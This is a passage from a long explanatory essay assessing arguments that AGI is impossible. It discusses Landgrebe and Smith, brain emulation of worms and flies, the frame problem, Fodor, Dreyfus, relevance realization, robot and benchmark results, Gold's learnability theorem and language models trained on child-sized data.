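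He also doubts that an AGI would need such a good model, and compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas he would ask whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People act on incomplete knowledge all the time, and he thinks they have to, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act.

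Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not rely on a standard of perfection. They believe nobody can adequately model any complex system, including a parrot that handles an entirely new situation at the first attempt while looking for food. They say nobody knows how to emulate the parrot at any level of exactness. They attribute this to the biology of human mathematical ability, which they think can describe only regularities.

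This answers the complaint about perfection but doesn't supply the missing proof, because the fact that people don't know how a parrot does something is poor evidence that they could never find out. Engineers also don't always need a predictive model. Landgrebe and Smith told another pair of critics that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, and that a testing scheme need not be mathematical. If engineers can make good tyres by testing them, they might be able to make other things that way.

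### Unpredictable and still realistic

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a computer can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. The comparison helps their critics more than it helps them. Meteorologists divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Because the weather is chaotic, small errors in the starting measurements grow. If an error doubled every two days, it would be about 33,000 times as large after a month, and the forecast for a particular afternoon would be worthless. But the simulation would still produce fronts, rain and storms much like real ones, in roughly the right places and seasons.

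Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, makes the same point about hurricanes. Nobody can say days ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but a model can produce a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, a model of a particular woman might choose differently from her, especially when she was torn between two options. It would then be a poor copy of her, but it could still be as intelligent as people in general. Simon adds that synthesizers in the 1980s couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but musicians still made music with them.

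Landgrebe and Smith answered that a program isn't a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. This is true, but the program needs only the right abilities, whether or not it is a complex system. To show that it can't have them, they would have to show that its output must differ from a complex system's in some important way.

People who doubt that a brain can be modelled can reply that weather models work because physicists know the equations for moving air, and the same variables, such as temperature and pressure, describe it every day. Nobody has equations like these for thought. The weather example shows that a system can be reproduced even if nobody can predict it, but a modeller would still need a description of the brain.

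### If physics is computable

A model of the brain might come from physics. A phone and a horse consist of the same few kinds of particle, so a simulation of particles would not need new variables for every invention. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right and a brain is such a system, some program would do whatever the brain does.

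Deutsch's principle goes well beyond the Church-Turing thesis, which covers only procedures that a person could follow by rote. It is a conjecture about physics that rests on large assumptions. The laws of nature must be computable, which the physicist Roger Penrose doubts. A finite system's behaviour also must not depend on infinitely many decimal places of some quantity, because no computer could store them all. Deutsch's universal machine is a quantum computer, since a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in his strict sense. Still, an ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum computer would do as accurately as anyone likes, though it may take exponentially longer. The principle does not cover how long a simulation would take or how anyone would set it up.

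Landgrebe and Smith's main objection is that nobody can get the information needed to set up a simulation of a brain. It would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as those of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Storing a single byte for each particle would take 100 trillion terabytes, and a full quantum description would take far more. They don't claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had all this information, so their argument doesn't rule out a computer running a mind from the right description.

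Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will measure a brain particle by particle, but probably nobody would need to. A cup of coffee disturbs an enormous number of those particles, and the person who drinks it can still hold a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that intelligence requires all of the brain's processes because drugs that disturb only some of them can impair the whole brain, but the drugs' effects show only that some of the details matter.

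They also object that an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one course through an unpredictable world and would be no better at forecasting it. Both limits also apply to every human being.

### Working out a program from the outside

Behaviour is another possible source of information for a model of the brain. In 1950 Turing gave a reason to doubt that anyone could work out a program just by watching what it does. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried, and he doubted that a thousand years would be long enough. Later writers named this argument Turing's Wager and applied it to the brain, which is far more complicated than his program.

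Turing's opponents said that people couldn't be machines because nobody could write down the rules that people follow. Turing, who was defending the idea of thinking machines, replied that his program followed rules that an observer couldn't have written down either. The same reply works against the argument that computation doesn't produce human behaviour because there is no mathematical model of it.

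The Wager applies to an observer who sees only questions and answers, whereas neuroscientists can look inside the brain. Ozkirli and colleagues argued in 2025 that even this may not be enough, because computational complexity may limit how well researchers can map the brain onto behaviour. Such a limit would make brains hard to explain but not necessarily hard to copy, since copying something doesn't require understanding it.

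### A worm, a fly and a cubic millimetre of mouse

Whole brain emulation means reproducing a brain's processes on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would reproduce the processes in her brain that hold the memory. To build one, researchers have to map the connections between neurons, record the neurons' activity and make a model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

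The easiest case is the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but researchers are still far from a full emulation. OpenWorm, a collaborative project begun in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but not the worm's ability to follow chemical trails, find a comfortable temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds.

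In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned its wiring diagram into a model with very simple neurons, which successfully predicted how certain circuits control feeding and grooming. Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco that connected this model to a simulated body and announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the simulated fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating.

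The company acknowledges that its model uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Separately trained programs turn those commands into leg movements. It also says that what the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does, and that the model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained it to walk. The training compensated for using the wrong animal's brain. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly is not a full copy.

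The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons at once, roughly 1% of the total. Models of mouse cortex therefore have to infer most of their connections, and nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain. The largest mapped piece of human brain is less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have run networks nearly the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with simplified neurons and mainly to test whether the hardware could run them.

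Lack of data is a bigger obstacle than computing speed or memory. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and in mammals this will probably remain extremely difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern chip is fast enough to run a simple model of a whole mouse brain, although it has far too little memory.

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that they would have expected this, since modellers have worked for decades on a worm with 300 neurons. But the researchers blame missing measurements, some of which are becoming much cheaper. Mapping one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm diagram and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. The partial successes also count against the book's argument. A worm is a living thing, and so a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's criteria, yet modellers have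 reproduced some of its behaviour.

### Systems that nobody modelled

Developers of language models choose the general form of a network, and training adjusts its weights until it gives good answers. They don't start from a model of a brain. If machines can acquire human abilities this way, emulating a brain is not the only route to AGI, so the difficulty of modelling brains doesn't rule AGI out.

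Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained network is still a mathematical model, even though an optimisation procedure set its weights. They accept the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. However, the theorem assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, covers only a limited range of inputs, and doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. If human life is non-ergodic, they argue, future situations will come from a different distribution than the past samples the network learned from, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

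Landgrebe and Smith are right that a network trained on past data has no guarantee of responding well to new situations, but people don't have one either. A child also learns from the past, with a brain that evolved in a much more distant past. Landgrebe and Smith believe that people can respond well to new situations without any preparation. As materialists, they must also believe that a physical system does this without a guarantee. They would need some further reason to think that a trained network couldn't.

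Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the evidence that networks are acquiring general abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flaws would have made models look worse than they were, because the tests rejected correct solutions. But models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, came out in 2025, leading models scored only about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new test was also harder, and they agree that faulty tests don't show AGI to be impossible.

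They predict that machines will fail tests that keep changing and that developers can't train for, because, they say, machines can't cope with sequences of symbols that are absent from their training data. Read literally, that claim is already false, since almost any long answer from a chatbot is a sequence nobody had written before. If it refers to new kinds of problems, the prediction can be fairly tested, and machines could pass or fail.

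Landgrebe and Smith make one exception for practical intelligence, which they think no training data could ever cover. It works unconsciously and, in their view, underlies the rest of human thought. But a machine can learn a skill from people's movements even if they can't describe it. The programs that move the legs of Eon's virtual fly learned to walk by imitating real flies.

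## Does observing require a living body?

Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), recalled beginning a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. A lecture room contains endlessly many things to write down, such as the number of buttons on the lecturer's coat or the distance from each pencil to the nearest window. Popper concluded that observation is always selective and needs a task, an interest or a problem. He added, drawing on the psychologist David Katz, that a hungry animal divides its surroundings into edible and inedible things, while a fleeing animal sees escape routes and hiding places.

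A camera records the whole scene in front of it without picking out any part. If observing means picking out what matters, a sceptic can ask how a machine could observe when nothing matters to it. Some philosophers argue that selecting what is relevant can't be a computation, and some biologists add that only a living thing can do it.

### When to stop thinking

AI researchers first met this difficulty as a puzzle in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and called the frame problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program has rules stating that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. The program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. It can prove that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule stating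 that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer could add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 rules.

The obvious remedy is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. For example, we would assume that moving an object doesn't change its color, but drop that conclusion if we learned that someone had moved it into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers have developed logics that allow for exceptions and have more or less solved the technical problem.

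Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of working out which beliefs are relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its belief about where the cup is, and if there was a spoon in the cup, its belief about the spoon too. A robot that knew as much as a person couldn't check all its beliefs each time it moved an arm, so it should check only the relevant ones. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Which beliefs are relevant depends on what the robot is doing. If it is making tea, it needs to know that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to know that the shelf is bare. A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, and for that it would need to know which features are relevant. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus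 called this a regress of contexts.

It is harder to explain how anyone works out that they should look up bananas and mandolins than to give the robot a large enough memory. A search engine can find every page that mentions both in a fraction of a second.

Fodor had done more than almost anyone to establish the computational theory of mind, but in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that computation could explain specialised parts of the mind but not the central part, where people combine what they know and make plans. *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) sets out his reasoning. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow upsets a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there, so how much a thought complicates a plan depends on the rest of the plan. But computation depends only on a symbol's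 form, which is the same in both plans. Fodor concluded that computation can't explain why the thought matters in one case and not in the other.

According to Ludwig and Schneider, this argument defeats itself because one of its premises is false by Fodor's own definitions. He assumed that if the relevant property of a thought were fixed, the thought would have to complicate every plan by the same amount. But a fixed property can affect different plans differently. A program that compares "no wind" with each plan can find a clash with "sail" and none with "drive". Pinker replied in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that Fodor had attacked the idea that the mind is built like a Turing machine, which someone can reject while still holding that the mind computes. In a neural network, for instance, thousands of considerations can affect one another at once.

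These replies remove Fodor's reason for thinking that computation can't be sensitive to context, but they don't explain how a person or a machine finds what is relevant, which Ludwig and Schneider treat as a separate problem. People solve it imperfectly, as when they forget the spoon in the cup. Fodor accepted that people use rules of thumb, but he pointed out that a rule of thumb for ignoring most of what one knows already contains a judgement about what to ignore. He was right that this judgement has to come from somewhere, but it could come from evolution or learning without anyone writing it down.

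### Skill without rules

Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought that people avoid the regress because they never start from neutral facts. They are already in a situation, with a body that has needs and habits, and some things in the situation stand out at once. With his brother Stuart, an engineer, he described how people learn to drive. A beginner changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver changes gear when the car sounds and feels right, and usually can't state a rule for it. In the brothers' view, the experienced driver no longer follows rules, even unconsciously.

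AI in the 1980s gave Dreyfus a good deal of support. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) describes the expert systems of that time, programs that applied rules taken from specialists. One, XCON, worked out configurations for customers' computers and was saving its owner an estimated $25 million a year by 1986. But builders often found that experts couldn't explain what they knew. In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to give computers common sense by writing it down. His system, Cyc, came to hold millions of everyday facts, but according to the article it never made an expert system behave like a human.

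The article tentatively concludes that human intelligence is not computable. The history it recounts supports only the weaker claim that people can't write their know-how down as rules. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Dreyfus recognised this difference. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a body like theirs. In terms of learning theory, he was claiming that only a human body supplies the right inductive bias, and he may be right, but only experiments could show it.

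### What is a screwdriver for?

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) used the idea that relevance depends on living bodies to argue that no computer program can be an AGI. They start from the affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an animal's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door keeps someone out. Affordances depend on the animal as well as the object, since a twig offers a perch to a sparrow but not to a cow.

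People often find new affordances by improvising. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, stir the paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window, hold up a seedling or injure somebody. The list is hard to complete because opening the tin depends on the flat tip, stirring on the length and wedging on the thickness of the handle. The uses also depend on what else is around and what somebody wants, both of which keep changing. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses indefinite rather than infinite, meaning that nobody can state the uses in advance.

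They add that one use doesn't follow from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and people can also crack coconuts on its corners. Someone who knew only that it made a good paperweight couldn't deduce that it would open a coconut. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list these uses in advance or deduce them from one another.
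3. A program can only deduce what follows from the categories its makers gave it, openly or implicitly.
4. Therefore no program can find truly new uses, and AGI is impossible on any machine equivalent to a Turing machine.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a box of Lego, which allows a vast number of combinations but only those that the bricks permit. A person with a knife and sticky tape can make things outside that range. They think putting the program in a robot doesn't help. A robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block may discover, by moving about at random, that the block is hard and sharp. But it can't tell that this discovery brings it closer to its goal and that pushing the block to the left doesn't. If the task takes several such discoveries, the robot will succeed only by luck. They also cite simulations of evolution such as Avida, whose digital creatures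 can become predators or parasites but eventually stop growing more complex.

### From "no list" to "no algorithm"

The second step is that no complete list of uses exists, and the fourth is that no algorithm can find new ones. The third is meant to connect them, but it relies on a confusion between two kinds of category. A digital picture of a million pixels, each with 24 binary digits, is one of a fixed set of possible pictures. That set already contains a sharp photograph of each thing anyone will ever invent. A program that works on pixels has predefined categories, as Roli and colleagues say, but they are categories of pixel, not of things or their uses, and the program can form new categories from them. People start from fixed inputs too, since human colour vision depends on three kinds of cell in the retina.

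Roli and colleagues also concede that a program could deduce how to open the coconut if it knew that the engine block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't seem to notice that none of these facts is about using an engine block as a nutcracker, so general knowledge of hardness, weight and shape can lead a program to uses that nobody listed. They would say that such a use isn't truly new because it was implicit in what the program knew, but by that standard a person who knows the same facts hasn't found anything truly new either.

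Their conclusion that some of what organisms do is not Turing-computable has a further problem. Turing's theorem about the halting problem concerns a precisely defined question with a right answer in every case. By Roli and colleagues' own account, the uses of a screwdriver are not a well-defined set, so a theorem of that kind can't apply to them. Jaeger and other co-authors later addressed this point, writing that if organisms can't be completely formalised, it no longer makes sense to ask whether they are computable. They regard this as the stronger claim, but it rules out a proof like Turing's and leaves open how well a program could do at any particular task. No one can find every use of a screwdriver, so a program doesn't have to find them all to match people.

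Roli and colleagues anticipated the objection that neural networks learn their own categories. They replied that the data and the training method fix those categories implicitly, and that the designers choose the score the network learns to improve. But the designers don't choose what the network has to learn to raise that score. Language models, for example, have had to learn a great deal about screwdrivers. Roli and colleagues also say that an organism acts partly from its own internal history, whereas a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs. A commenter on *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a forum discussion of their article, answered that the gigabytes of weights a language model acquires in training are such a history.

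### Goals that nobody assigned

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain what organisms have that programs lack. "Relevance realization" is a term from co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, for the ability to pick out what matters in a situation. The paper distinguishes small worlds, such as chess, where every problem is well defined, from the large world in which animals live. An algorithm always works in a small world, because someone has already decided what its symbols stand for and what counts as a solution.

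Jaeger and colleagues' main argument is a version of Dreyfus's regress. To search for the best action, a program needs to know which actions and which features of the situation to consider. Choosing these is a second search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because something has to recognise which rule suits the situation. Relevant features also have no common property by which a program could identify them. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that people and animals must frame their problems by some means other than computation.

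They look for such a means in the way living things make themselves. A cell uses its enzymes to build its membrane, its other parts and more enzymes, and it dies if this process stops. Keeping itself going is therefore the one goal that nobody assigned to it. Things are good or bad for the cell depending on how they affect that goal, so a bacterium is attracted to sugar and repelled by poison, without needing to be aware of any of this. They argue that a program has nothing to lose, and so has no reason to find one thing more relevant than another. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, had already argued on similar grounds that artificial "agents" will never be agents in the proper sense.

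Roli and colleagues draw mathematical support from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computable model can completely capture a system whose parts all produce one another. They acknowledge that other researchers have since written a program that models Rosen's diagram of such a system, but maintain that some behaviour of real organisms will be missing from any model.

The bacterium is an awkward example for this theory. Jaeger and colleagues describe its response to sugar as an evolved habit with very little flexibility, and a short program can do much the same by keeping its direction while the sugar increases and otherwise trying a new one. Evolution stopped the regress by building in a response that had worked for the bacterium's ancestors, and training could stop it in a machine through similar trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues object that a machine's goals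 come from outside. But a bacterium didn't choose its goals either, and where a goal came from doesn't determine how well a system can pursue it.

They also concede that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, and claim only that it can't fully capture the process. Roli and colleagues likewise allow that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities". If AGI means a machine that can do what people can do, these concessions leave it possible unless some human task requires the part that no program can capture, and neither article identifies such a task.

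### Can a machine have something to lose?

An engineer could also try to meet the demand directly. A robot vacuum cleaner already has a simple need, because its charging station becomes relevant when its battery runs low. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed going much further, with soft robots that could be damaged and would have to maintain themselves. Jaeger and colleagues would call this an imitation of motivation, because in their view only a being that can perish is truly driven to go on. Roli and colleagues are open to robots built from living cells, so their argument, if it worked, would rule out AGI on a computer but not every artificial mind.

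Some recent replies come from people who share the view that minds depend on living bodies. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* starts from a problem for that view, which had long implied that nothing without a living perspective could use language as well as chatbots now do. Either chatbots make sense of the world in their own way, or using language well doesn't require making sense of it. The article prefers the first answer and proposes treating language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. It also says that they have overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice. Both answers allow a machine without a living body to use language well, so the choice between them doesn't affect the question of what machines can do.

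Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, denies that language models understand meaning, and asks how they do so well without understanding it. A person understands a remark from the situation in which someone makes it, whereas a model has only the surrounding text. Durt argues that the patterns in human writing are so closely tied to human life that they make up for the missing situation remarkably well. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), however, argues that language models only get round the symbol grounding problem, which is how words come to be connected with the things they stand for. They rely on the connections people have already made, according to the paper, and can add nothing to those connections.

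That criticism is partly right about observation. A model trained only on text relies on what people have already noticed. It would need a camera or some other source of its own data to notice something nobody has reported. Many models now have such a source, so researchers can test how well machines observe.

### Choosing what to ignore

The frame problem has become a test for language models. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models to act as a guide in a city and gave them ten facts about it, including that children were playing in a square, mimosa was in bloom, trains were late and a block of flats might collapse. The models had to direct someone to the library, say which facts mattered, and revise the route when a path near the café closed. Each model tried five times, and several of the commercial ones scored consistently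 high. The study was small, and listing the ten facts made the problem much easier than it would be in a real city, where a guide has no such list.

Other researchers have found the old difficulties in language models. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that the models' mistakes in puzzles about actions closely match the frame problem and the two related problems of working out an action's indirect effects and knowing everything that has to be true before it can succeed. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

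In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) used Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization to design R3Con, a program that answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. R3Con first summarises what each document contributes to the question. Then it rereads every document in the light of the other summaries, because something that looked unimportant may now matter. In their example, the question is whom the vampire killed in Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. On the second reading, R3Con connects this report with the ship's log, in which the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel, and identifies the dead man as the captain.

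R3Con found all 13 victims, which nine other systems failed to do. On two sets of test questions, it beat the best of them by about 20 and 8 percentage points. A user still has to ask the question, so R3Con has no goals of its own in Jaeger's sense. But its algorithm does revise what counts as relevant after learning more, which is a large part of what the theory describes. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that R3Con follows Vervaeke's original 2012 account, which they consider still computational and have tried to ground in the biology of living things.

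### Unfamiliar kitchens and tangled lines

In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its training data included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes, and much more data from other robots and the web. The company tested it in three homes that were not in the training data, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms, for example by putting dishes in the sink. A version trained on data from 104 places did about as well as one also trained on data from the test homes. A version trained without the pictures and text from the web was worse at handling new kinds of object. In November 2025 the company reported that a later model had folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

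These robots found the sink and distinguished the dishes from everything else in a room that nobody had described to them, although they are not alive. Roli and colleagues could fairly answer that putting a plate in a sink is the normal use of a sink, so the robots coped with new places but did not discover new affordances. Robots are still far less reliable than people. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 long household tasks in simulation, the winning entry earned only about 26% of the available credit.

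AI has made much more progress on common sense in words. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, "it" must be the trophy. Language models scored above 90% by about 2019, close to human scores. SimpleBench, a harder test of everyday reasoning about space, time and people, includes questions designed to mislead. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on it in 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in late 2025, compared with 83.7% for a small group of people.

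AI models were weaker at seeing, at least at the start of 2026. BabyVision, published that January, is a set of 388 visual puzzles that need almost no language or knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle or spotting a small difference between shapes. Adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.7% and did worse than six-year-olds. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the gap may have changed. The failures are hard to blame on a lack of needs or goals, because each puzzle's instructions specify exactly what to look for.

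## Can machines learn from experience as people do?

The six-year-olds who outscored Gemini 3 Pro on BabyVision had learned to see without anyone preparing a training set for them, and had learned to talk in much the same way. People who doubt that machines can learn like this may mean that no algorithm could learn what a child learns, that a machine would need far more data than a child does, or that a machine stops learning when its training ends, while a person goes on learning for life. Only the first would be a limit on computation itself. The other two, even if true, might apply only to current methods.

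### Ha, haha, hahaha

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can learn a language from examples alone. In his model, the learner hears one correct sentence after another and guesses the language after each one. Every sentence of the language turns up eventually, but nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again.

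Suppose that every sentence is the syllable "ha", said one or more times. In one possible language the longest sentence is "ha", in another it is "haha", and so on for every length. There is also an unlimited language, with no longest sentence. A learner has heard sentences of up to five syllables. If it guesses the unlimited language and the limit is really five, every later sentence will fit that guess, so it will never discover its mistake. If it always guesses the smallest language that fits the sentences it has heard, it avoids that mistake, but it will keep changing its guess forever when the language is unlimited.

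Gold proved that no better strategy exists. A speaker of the unlimited language can repeat "ha" until the learner guesses the one-syllable language. The learner must eventually guess it, because otherwise it would fail when that language was the right answer. The speaker then adds "haha" until the learner guesses the two-syllable language, and so on. The learner eventually hears every sentence of the unlimited language but never settles on it. The same argument works for any collection that includes every language with a finite number of sentences and at least one with an infinite number.

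The proof doesn't limit the learner's computing power or assume that the learner follows an algorithm, so it applies to children as much as to computers. Children learn to talk, so Gold's conditions can't describe their situation. Gold suggested that children might get corrections nobody had noticed, or that human languages might be a much narrower collection than the theorem needs. For example, if the learner knew in advance that the limit was at most ten syllables or that there was no limit, it could guess the smallest language that fits what it has heard, switch to the unlimited one on hearing more than ten syllables, and always succeed.

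Frequencies help too. Suppose that one sentence in ten of the unlimited language has more than five syllables. A learner who hears 100 random sentences, none longer than five syllables, can be nearly sure that the language isn't the unlimited one, which would produce such a sample with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In 1969 James Horning proved that evidence of this kind makes a broad class of grammars learnable from correct examples alone. Language models use it when they learn to predict the next word.

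### Is the dog that is barking hungry?

Many linguists have seen Gold's theorem as support for Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky holds that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from the sentences they heard, so some of that knowledge must be inborn.

His best-known example is how English speakers form questions. To make a question from "the dog is hungry", a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who has heard only short sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is", or that it is to move the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "the dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker says. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got 30 children aged three to five to ask questions like this.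 The children made various mistakes, but none of them made this one.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that sentences that could teach a child the right rule are less rare than Chomsky had supposed. Experiments with neural networks have since supported both sides. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on about nine million words of conversation with young children, and the networks' questions fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial examples that fitted both rules. The transformers consistently learned the main-clause rule when they were trained to predict every word, but often failed to when they were trained only to turn statements into questions.

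The last result suggests that a small change in how a network learns can give it the bias it needs. Chomsky, who describes grammar as a computational system, may well be right that a child starts with helpful assumptions about language, but his argument does not rule out an algorithm that starts with them too.

### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky and others have also argued that language models have too little bias to resemble people, because they can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering English. In one version, they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In another, they shuffled them in a fixed pattern that depended on the sentence's length. In a third, they put the verb's ending four words late, as in "she walk to the old bridge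 *s* every morning". They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from scratch on each version and measured how well it predicted the text.

GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. Random order was the hardest to learn, while some of the milder changes made little difference. Kallini and colleagues used only one kind of model and only English, and other researchers soon questioned what the results showed. According to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the difficult languages were simply more complex or more random than English, and models learned several other impossible languages easily. Tim Hunter objected the same year that the test included languages with rules that count words, but no comparison language with rules that depend on phrases, as the rules of real languages do.

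Xiulin Yang and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 12 languages. GPT-2 usually found a real language easier than the impossible versions of it, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. The model therefore seems to have a weaker bias towards human languages than people have. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) similarly argues that language models also learn languages that people might never learn, even from the same input.

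This is a serious problem for using a language model as a theory of how children learn, but not for building a machine that only has to learn what children learn, since being able to learn additional languages is not a failing. The weaker bias may still be a disadvantage, because it leaves more possibilities for the evidence to rule out.

### How many words does it take?

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a twelve-year-old has heard at most about 84 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is very roughly 27 trillion words, or 300,000 times as many as the twelve-year-old has heard.

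Children also take in a great deal through their eyes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest language models have read, around 10¹⁴ bytes. But what they see can't be the main reason children need so few words, because blind children learn to talk with little or no delay.

Part of the difference is that models learn far more than any child, including dozens of languages and much of what people have written about law, medicine and computer code. To find out how much text is needed to learn a language alone, researchers have run a contest called the BabyLM Challenge since 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that entrants train models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words, and compete on tests of grammar and other skills. One test, BLiMP, gives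 the model pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct one.

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, got about 81% of the BLiMP pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. An individual person agrees with the official answers about 89% of the time. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, the same models scored only about 55% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. Training on about as much language as a child receives brought the models close to human performance on grammar but taught them very little about the world.

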